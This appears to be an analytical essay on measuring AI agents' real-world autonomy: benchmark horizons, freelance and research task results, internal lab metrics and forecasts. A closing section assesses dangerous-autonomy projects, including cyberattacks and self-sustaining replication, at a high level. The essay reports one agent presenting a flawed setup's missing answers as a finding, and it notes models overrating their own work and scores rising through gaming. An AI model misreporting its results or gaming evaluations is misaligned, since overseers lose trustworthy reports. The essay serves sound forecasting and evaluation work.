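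An agent can average 82% and still produce no acceptable work, because acceptable work must meet every requirement. Suppose a task has 15 equally difficult, independent requirements. An agent that meets each one 82% of the time will meet all of them 5% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it will succeed on 46% of attempts, and at 99%, on 86%. Most of the rise in acceptable work would therefore come after the average score was already high. In practice the requirements differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be scoring points on the easier ones, in which case the remaining 18 points could take longer to gain than the first 82.

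Hong found that models doing the research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts, and struggle to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

One experiment from the October round shows how these faults can ruin a result. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot study of other models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup first, raised the limit and run the study again.

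The graphics task went wrong in a different way. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information in its chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's designer produced something much simpler. It was probably easier for the model to identify what the examples contained than what their designers had left out.

Even so, Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When tasks are removed as models master them, a later score of zero tasks passed understates progress because it covers only the remaining tasks.

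These tasks come from one small organisation, and the people who normally do them graded the work. Staff may mark down work just because it differs from their own. But they know which findings are old and which mistakes matter, and an outsider could easily have accepted Astra's pilot study.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in 23 fields including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

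In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The few early successes included making sound effects for a game, separating a singer's voice from the music, drawing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and coding interactive charts. Models could produce most of these directly as a single file. Agents did badly when they had to keep separate parts consistent or inspect the finished product. In one architectural project, the house looked different from one view to the next. Other agents delivered corrupt files or a video only a few seconds long when the client had asked for several minutes.

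A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that 45.6% of the early failures were work below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. The reader saw in these failures the same weakness in open-ended judgment as in Epoch's results. That may be true of much of the first group, but it fits the second poorly, because an agent can find out that a video is several minutes too short by opening the file. Some of the later progress may therefore have come from better tools for handling images, sound and 3D models, and from agents checking their work before delivering it.

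The length of the projects explains only part of the early failures. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a success rate of about 20% on 11.5-hour tasks, using a METR curve with a slope of 0.6. It succeeded on only 1.7% of the projects, the rate the same curve gives for a time horizon about 4.4 doublings shorter. At the current pace, that is a lag of 16 months.

The same calculation gives a much smaller lag for Fable 5.2. If it has the 27-hour horizon that METR reports for the best public models, the curve predicts 68%, and the measured 41.3% is only 1.8 doublings short, or six to seven months. This may understate the lag, because METR's new tasks seem harder than its old ones. Extending the old trend gives a horizon of 68 hours, which would make the lag just over three doublings, or about 11 months.

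By either figure, freelance work has been catching up with software tasks. The calculation is rough because it uses one median project to represent jobs that take anywhere from a few hours to several weeks, and it uses the slope from software. But if human grading always slowed progress, we would expect the opposite result.

Freelance projects favour AI agents in one respect, because clients must give a stranger most of the context in the brief. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that depend on continuing discussion with the client. An employee's work more often depends on what was said in earlier meetings.

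### What judgment consists of

People use "judgment" to mean several things that a test doesn't capture. An agent may be unable to test its work, lack facts about the setting, or not know the grader's standard. The table shows which of these problems each failure above involved. Some entries are inferences from how the tasks worked.

| Failure | Could the agent test its work? | Did it have the facts? | Did it know the standard? |
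|---|---|---|---|
| Code that breaks a project's formatting rules | Yes, with a program | Yes | It could find the rules in the project |
| A freelance video that is much too short | Yes, by checking its length | Yes | Yes, from the brief |
| Epoch's cluttered chart | Only by looking at it | Yes | Only through examples |
| The token budget that was too low | Yes, because many runs returned nothing | Yes | Yes, since the study needed answers |
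| Evaluations that METR couldn't use | Partly, by trying them on models | Probably not all | Probably only in part |
| Badly scored philosophical arguments | No | Yes, in the argument itself | Only loosely, because good judges differ |

No single deficiency explains every row, so judgment isn't one feature the way task length is. Better access to documents would help with METR's evaluations but not with the philosophical arguments. A written style guide might have fixed Epoch's chart. Neither would have prevented the error in the pilot study, where the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

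That case looks more like the failures in long runs, where agents saw evidence of an early error but seldom acted on it. The agent needed to judge which was more likely, that a fifth of the runs had hit a real limit of the models or that its own settings were wrong. Experienced researchers learn to judge this from many failed experiments. In terms of the six features, the agent had a weak world model of how experiments go wrong, and agents could improve at this through practice with quick feedback.

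Choosing between ideas is harder to reduce to the other features. An agent picking a research direction can't learn which project will succeed from the organisation's files, even with perfect access to them, and the result may take months to arrive. Greenblatt's "taste" is close to this. Some people reliably choose better than others with the same information, so there is a skill to learn, but it is difficult to tell whether an agent has learned it without waiting for the results.

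The models' preference for their own work makes this problem worse. Suppose each draft of a report has a 30% chance of being good enough. If an agent writes four independent drafts, at least one will be good enough 76% of the time. An agent that can recognise a good draft gets nearly all of that benefit. One that chooses at random still has only a 30% chance after four times the work, so it can reasonably rely on its first attempt. In code, tests can identify a good attempt, which is the main point of the argument from checkability. In other work the agent has to judge for itself, and even a modest weakness in judgment can cancel out a large advantage in producing drafts.

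To measure how much each shortage matters, researchers could give agents the same Epoch task four times, first without help, then adding the relevant internal documents, then the full list of requirements, and finally one round of comments from an employee. If the list closed most of the gap, unstated standards would be the main cause. If the agents still chose weak ideas with all this help, the difficulty would be in choosing good ones. METR's and Epoch's existing tests don't separate these explanations because they compare complete models on complete tasks.

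### Whether the gap is closing

Agents seem to be improving quickly at meeting ordinary professional standards. Results from code review, freelance projects and Epoch's chart-making all suggest this, although the tasks and graders differ too much to form a single trend.

Progress at choosing what to do is less clear. METR saw improvement on its hard-to-score tasks, but the evaluations its staff wanted remained out of reach in November, and even Fable 5.2 failed Epoch's research tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differed by 17 points despite having about the same benchmark results, which suggests that higher benchmark scores don't automatically bring better work. The difference may equally mean that one company has found a way to train for the qualities that Epoch's staff reward, in which case the gap could close faster than progress on coding would suggest.

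Developers can train models on human grades, but this is far slower than training on automated tests. To reduce the human grading needed, they can have people write lists of requirements, as Epoch did, and train a model to apply them. That should work well for documentation, layout and missing files. It will work less well for original research if the grading model has the same biases as the model it grades and scores that model's work above better work. Developers would then need real-world results to correct the grading model.

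## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies can review the jobs their staff gave to agents and see how each turned out. These records cover real work, but only the work staff chose to delegate.

### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the coding agents that its research organisation uses. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether the coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

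Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents often needed help. In the latest six months of data, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) uses an updated method that counts only tasks agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

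| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, the improvement on the shorter tasks corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon, and the improvement on the longer ones to about 2.1. Over seven months, those are doubling times of 4.0 and 3.3 months, compared with the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents were improving about as fast at OpenAI's real research work as on benchmarks, though their level of performance differed between the two.

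Anthropic found in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, that Claude also succeeded less often for people outside the company when a task would take a human longer. The analysis used a million chats and a million transcripts from business software in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its figures, which removed many of the tasks that are hard to check. If nobody can tell whether an agent's analysis was right, the analysis counts as neither a success nor a failure. The figures therefore provide little evidence about how well agents do on such tasks.

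The other choice is to count only unassisted successes. A researcher might step in to correct a mistake, supply a fact the agent couldn't have known, or add a request they had just thought of. Only the need for a correction is clearly the agent's failure. If people still stepped in during more than half of the successful longer tasks in October, agents would have completed over 70% of those tasks with help included, twice the unassisted rate. This figure is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

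### Watching training runs and writing inference code

Success varied even more by type of work than by task length. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

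On a METR curve, a difference that large equals four doublings, or a lag of over 14 months if the tasks were equally long. But the two rates aren't adjusted for task length. If a typical monitoring task would take a person half an hour and a typical inference task eight hours, length alone could explain the whole difference.

The two jobs also differ in ways that fit the other features. An agent monitoring a training run can find most of the facts it needs in logs and charts. Many problems have familiar signs, such as a sudden jump in the model's error or a machine that stops responding. The situation usually changes over minutes or hours, so an agent can take 30 seconds to respond without being late. Timing was a much bigger obstacle in Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks and with OSWorld 2.0's moving pop-ups, where the agent had to act within a narrow window.

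Monitoring may also look easier than it is because most checks probably find nothing wrong. If four out of five runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 80% of the time. To judge how well agents monitor, we would need to know how many of the real problems they caught.

Inference code has to be fast as well as correct. Its speed depends on how chips, memory and other software interact, and some faults appear only under heavy traffic. To make the code faster, an engineer may have to find a new way to arrange the calculation. So the job probably combines hidden state with novelty, and a realistic test needs expensive hardware.

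A program can check a change to inference code by timing the new version and comparing its output with that of the old one. This helps an agent recognise a good idea, but the agent still has to come up with one, so easy checking isn't enough for agents to do well at this work. The GSO benchmark, where agents make programs faster, has the same combination of an exact score and a solution that is hard to think of.

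Staff may also give agents unusually hard inference work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these tasks as complex inference coding. If engineers do the simple inference tasks themselves in a few minutes, or an older tool already handles them, the 25% applies only to the harder tasks that remain.

OpenAI staff say that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, a job with a lot of hidden state. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead.

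Many of the facts an agent needs to work on OpenAI's infrastructure are probably in code, error messages and internal documents, even though outsiders know almost nothing about it. An agent can also often test a repair at once. Hidden state may therefore delay capability mainly where nobody has recorded the facts, or where finding them is slow or expensive. The evidence is anecdotal, as OpenAI acknowledges, but it fits the experiments in which agents did much better when they could look things up and correct themselves.

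### Judgment and poor output

In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the research judgment of the agents they use and complained about "AI slop", meaning poor work that AI produces in bulk, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

They also credited people with the ideas that OpenAI had sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

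This is some evidence that agents can contribute original ideas in at least one heavily studied field, but weaker evidence that they can tell which ideas are worth pursuing. An agent can give a researcher one good idea among 20 suggestions without showing any judgment. In Epoch AI's tests, agents also seemed weak at judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. That share understates the importance of planning, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence while its code may run to thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

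Academic scientists seem to divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to propose topics when they were exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

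After about a third of their requests, users followed up to get the output clarified, checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. People may check expert work more carefully even when it is right, so a follow-up isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

Agents can be useful even when their output is poor. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but people who thought the output was mostly slop would be unlikely to offer so much.

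### Why the companies' figures can't be lined up

Google DeepMind's figures seem to show much less autonomy than OpenAI's. AI made 91.3% of the company's code changes in September, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the main code) were fully autonomous. For the other 88.1%, a person still had to set the direction, correct the agent over several rounds or rewrite central parts.

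The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much work agents can do alone. Google's "fully autonomous" category also allows up to two rounds of human instruction, so a task in which a researcher corrected the agent once could count as autonomous at Google but not as an unassisted success at OpenAI.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research while people remained involved. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Here the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be valuable even if a person guides nearly every change.

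Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) instead describes leading as making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, so an agent could meet the first definition without coming close to the second.

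| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | Delegated tasks with a clear outcome | Merge requests | AI research and development work, weighted by human working time |
| What qualifies | The agent finishes without intervention | Fewer than three rounds of human instruction | Claude does most of the task from a broad prompt, under supervision |
| Result | 46% of 2–4 hour tasks and 35% of 4–8 hour tasks | 11.9% | 26% |
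| Month (2026) | October | September | August |

The same laboratory could score very differently on these three measures. Suppose a week of its work would take people 100 hours. Researchers give agents 40 one-hour tasks, and the agents finish 30 of them alone. People lead the remaining 60 hours of work, with some help from AI. Each delegated task produces one merge request, and the human-led work produces another 160.

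The agents scored 75% on a measure like OpenAI's (they succeeded on 30 of 40 tasks), 30% on one like Anthropic's (they led 30 of 100 hours), and 15% on one like Google's (30 of 200 merge requests were autonomous). So we can't conclude from the published percentages that Claude is more autonomous than Gemini, or that OpenAI's agents are ahead of both.

Anthropic's measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Epoch AI found that models tend to overrate their own work, and if Claude does too, the 26% may be too high. A constant bias would affect the increase since February less, but some of that increase may come from staff changing how they work.

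### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam estimated that 80% horizons were 33 times as long on benchmarks as in real use for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply very short real-world horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

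OpenAI's published success rates support the twelve-minute figure, even though the agents complete nearly half of three-hour tasks unaided. If we treat the two groups of tasks as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and draw a METR-style curve through the October results, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. Success falls only slowly between the two groups, so the curve is flat and reaches 80% only at much shorter task lengths.

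The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. In seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. At 50% success, though, performance on real work improved much faster than his headline comparison suggests.

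Two success rates are too few to determine the shape of a curve, and both are for tasks far longer than 16 minutes. Errors in the estimated human times also cause some short tasks to be classified as long and some long tasks as short, which makes the curve look flatter and the 80% horizon look shorter than they really are.

One of the three objections Naam records to his own argument concerns his use of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to estimate METR horizons. The index probably doesn't explain the 33-fold gap between benchmark and real horizons. With a real horizon of 12 minutes, that gap implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model. METR's best 50% horizon is 27 hours, which would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours if the usual fivefold difference applies, close to the 6.6-hour figure.

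The larger ratios are harder to defend. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September would be about as long as the best 50% horizon METR measured in November. Part of the difference may come from METR's newer tasks being harder for their length, but the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps depend heavily on the conversion from the index.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That wouldn't affect the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because Naam compared each company's real-world figure with benchmark estimates for its own models, but it does limit how far his conclusion extends. Anthropic's 26% measures a share of work rather than a horizon, so it can't settle whether Claude has a smaller gap. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail than OpenAI, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted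 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The most damaging objection is that some real tasks were impossible as set. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to reproduce a result that was wrong. If such tasks made up a fifth of the total at every length, no agent, however capable, could exceed 80% success, so none would have an 80% horizon.

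On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, the measured 80% horizon would be about 2.2 times shorter if 10% of tasks were impossible, and five times shorter if 15% were. A 19% share would account for the whole 33-fold gap. That share isn't absurd for research, where people often ask for things before knowing whether they can be done.

Impossible tasks can explain much less at 50% success. Even if they made up 19% of all tasks, they would shorten the 50% horizon only 1.7-fold. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures imply, so a roughly sevenfold gap, or just under three doublings, would remain. Some of that gap must come from counting every assisted success as a failure.

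Naam is therefore probably right that benchmarks considerably overstate what agents can do alone in real research. But the gap at 50% success is a better basis for forecasts than the gap at 80%, which a modest number of impossible tasks could greatly exaggerate. At the current pace, the 12-fold gap at 50% and the 33-fold gap at 80% are lags of about 13 and 18 months. The longer lag may still apply to agents that need to be reliable, since real users also give them vague or impossible tasks.

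### What people choose to delegate

All these figures depend on what people ask agents to do, which changes as models improve. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have assigned different tasks in October than in March. Such a change could raise or lower the figures.

Suppose agents complete 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If routine tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the routine share rises to 72%, the success rate becomes 46%. These are OpenAI's rates for March and October, so a large enough change in what researchers delegate could produce the entire improvement.

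Now suppose agents improve from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 10% to 40% on difficult ones. If researchers respond by raising the difficult share of their requests from 20% to 80%, the overall success rate falls from 50% to 48%. Someone who saw only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that agents had stopped improving.

OpenAI's researchers may have become more ambitious, since OpenAI reported that they were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by how long they take a human adjusts for the change in length, but not for tasks becoming vaguer or needing more original ideas. Agents also became part of nearly everyone's day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that median use in its research teams was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By October, according to The Rundown AI, over two thirds of the researchers typically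 had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point of their day. Having several agents makes it easier to try tasks that will probably fail.

Other changes would have raised the success rate even if the models had not improved. Agents' work on technical help and run monitoring, two of the jobs they do best, grew notably between January and August. Researchers also had months to learn how to write clearer requests and which files to supply. If they did, tasks would have had less hidden state because researchers were giving the agent more information.

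The available evidence can't show which effect was larger, so OpenAI's doubling time of three to four months is only weak support for a constant gap between benchmarks and real work. A company could test this by saving a random sample of delegated tasks, with the code and documents as they were at the time, and giving the same tasks to each new model. It could also ask researchers to record the tasks they chose not to delegate, and give a random few of those to an agent.

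The tasks that people keep for themselves matter most for predicting which capabilities will arrive last, but these tasks may hardly appear in company records until agents can almost do them. For example, if researchers don't trust agents to choose a research programme, they won't assign that work to them, and the agents' inability to do it won't lower any success rate.

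## What the features imply for forecasts of dangerous autonomy

Dangerous autonomy is the ability to carry out severely harmful projects, or to run AI research, with little human help. Forecasters usually estimate when it will arrive by starting from the current time horizon, choosing how long the dangerous project would take a skilled person, and counting the doublings in between. They then add time for anything that makes the project harder than benchmark tasks of the same length.

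That last adjustment can matter more than the rest of the calculation. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond METR's best measured horizon of 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take nine or ten months for agents to succeed on half of such projects. If a project's features shorten the horizon by a factor of eight, it would take about 20 months. If those features also halve the pace of progress, it would take about 40.

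### How horizon forecasts have fared

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised that figure because progress might have sped up. By March, she thought her forecast was far too low. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

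| Month (2026) | Forecast or measurement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| January | Cotra's forecast for the end of the year | 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, old task suite | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| March | Cotra's revised forecast for the end of the year | Over 100 hours |
| November | Best public models, new task suite | Up to 27 hours |

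Kinniment and colleagues measured the 27-hour horizon on a new and probably harder set of tasks, while both of Cotra's forecasts concerned tasks like the old ones. The result is close to the January forecast, but it doesn't show that the March revision was a mistake. If the horizon on the old suite doubled every 3.6 months from February, it would reach about 96 hours by the end of December, well above the January range and just short of the March figure. Cotra had also warned that METR might struggle to build new tasks of the same kind that were long enough to measure the best agents, which is roughly what happened.

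So we can't tell from the record which forecast was better. The dispute is also smaller than it looks, because 27 and 96 hours differ by fewer than two doublings, or less than seven months. Errors in the human times could account for much of that difference, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that such errors can shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Predictions of a slowdown have been less accurate so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months and predicted that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

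Cotra also doubts that task length will remain a useful measure. A one-hour bug fix is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and nobody runs a project of several years without splitting it up. If the same is true for agents, then agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months of skilled work.

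Those two cases give quite different dates. At the current pace, agents would reach an 80-hour horizon in about six months and a two-month horizon in about 13 months. Both dates are for 50% success, so reliable performance would take longer. After that, task length would no longer limit agents on projects that divide well, and the forecast would depend on the other features.

### Faster progress on well-defined tasks

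Extrapolating a horizon trend also assumes that the pace of progress stays constant, which it won't if agents speed up the research that produces better agents. METR investigated this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

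Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

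METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted evidence, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 1.9-fold speed-up was measured in benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR calls the link to broader ability uncertain. For predicting the last capabilities to arrive, this is a bigger limitation than the wide interval. If only half of each gain carried over to work that is hard to check, such work would be improving at 0.95 times the rate at which well-specified tasks improved before the speed-up. Progress on both kinds of work would have accelerated, but the gap between them would be growing.

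Even so, the estimate surprised professional AI forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the AI 2027 scenario, had updated its forecasts less than three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's findings to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is what four fifths of the 0.9 increase would give. Even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters thus predicted how good agents would be at software much more accurately than how much that would speed up research.

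Cotra argues that the effect on researchers must be far larger than 1.9. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
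3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to the result. The second step is the weakest because it assumes that more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on judging ideas, and need both in fixed proportions. Speeding up the coding tenfold would make them only 1.8 times as productive, and even instant coding would only double their output. They could become ten times as productive only if the work that agents can't speed up took at most a tenth of their original time.

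A true tenfold gain would therefore suggest that judgment is already a minor obstacle at Anthropic, or that agents help with it. If judgment still takes up half of researchers' time, the tenfold figure must be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the analysis behind this conclusion is redacted.

### A model in which one skill lags

Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it with no human researchers over the world's best human researchers with no AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. Their estimates for the first milestone range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. Mowshowitz (2026) is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*,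 putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and noting that when growth is exponential, small changes in acceleration can move the date a long way.

Much of the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and judging what they show. The group's model lets taste improve at a single rate. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant with the help of Claude Fable 5.2 in which one part of taste lags. It describes research as a chain:

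- **Small experiments:** researchers or agents try ideas cheaply, and their judgment determines how good the experiments are.
- **Transfer:** the best idea is tried in a full-sized model, and some share of the small-scale gain survives in the measured results.
- **Validity:** some share of the measured gain turns out to be real value, such as a model that is more useful to people.

Suppose a small experiment shows a gain of 10%, transfer is 60%, validity is 50%, and these shares multiply. The real gain is then 3%, and even perfect transfer would raise it only to 5%.

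The full-sized run soon shows whether an agent predicted transfer correctly, so transfer is easy to check and agents can practise predicting it. Validity is hard to check, and so harder to learn, because a score can rise through gaming or in ways that don't help anyone, and finding this out may take months of real use.

The model measures taste in standard deviations of skill among human researchers. Transfer improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If skill follows a bell curve, that would take a system from the level of the median researcher to above 99.8% of researchers. Validity improves by only 0.5, enough to go from the median to about the 69th percentile. Lowering validity's rate from 3 to 0.5 while keeping transfer's at 3 delays the model's arrival date for AI that dominates top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

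One lagging skill thus adds 20 months. This is much less than the sixfold difference in rates might suggest, because the model's years are years of progress at the 2025 pace. For example, improving validity by 3 standard deviations takes one such year at the fast rate and six at the slow one. If research is running five times as fast as in 2025, those six years of progress take a little over 14 months. Acceleration on checkable work can therefore shorten the wait for the lagging skill.

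The slow rate is the assumption that matters most, and it is a guess. It has validity improving at a sixth of the rate of transfer, whereas Greenblatt's guess about the pace of pretraining implies that judgment improves at a third to a half of the overall rate. A rate in that range should put the date between the model's two results. Evidence can't yet narrow this down because nobody has measured either kind of taste in agents on a scale of human researchers. Agents showed weak research judgment in tests by METR and Epoch AI, but those tests don't measure how fast it is improving.

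The two parts of taste are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. An agent might learn about validity by studying old research projects whose real-world results are already known, or from users' reactions to each new model. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will mostly come from deploying AI throughout the economy. Such data would arrive slowly at first, but it could grow quickly if companies put agents into many more jobs.

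The assumption about computing power could fail too. In the model, computing power grows by about 180% a year, almost tripling, regardless of what AI achieves. ronbodkin considers this reasonable for about two years if the market doesn't crash. The February 2029 date is 27 months after the post, slightly beyond that period. A boom set off by better AI would bring the date forward, and a collapse in investment would push it back. Most of the model's structure also comes from an earlier model that had just failed to predict a large acceleration.

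Both dates refer to AI that beats experts at practically everything, so neither is a forecast of dangerous autonomy. A system could be dangerous well before it masters every kind of office work.

### Features of three dangerous projects

The feature that agents learn to handle last may also differ between dangerous projects. In the table, "main features" are those likely to hold agents back most.

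| Project | Main features | Feature that matters less | Usual cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Weak checkability in choosing directions; novelty; length | Timing | Computing time, or a false result that nobody notices |
| Multi-step cyberattack | Hidden state; length; timing, if defenders respond | Weak checkability, since an agent can usually tell whether a step worked | Possible discovery |
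| Self-sustaining replication | Length, since the task has no natural end; hidden state; a changing environment | Novelty | One copy, unless it exposes the others |

#### Automated AI research

METR's recent tests show strong progress on the checkable parts of AI research. In the pilot experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The script's running time provides an exact score, so the experiment offers little evidence about choosing what to research.

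METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. Much of the evidence came from one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, based on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR also found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

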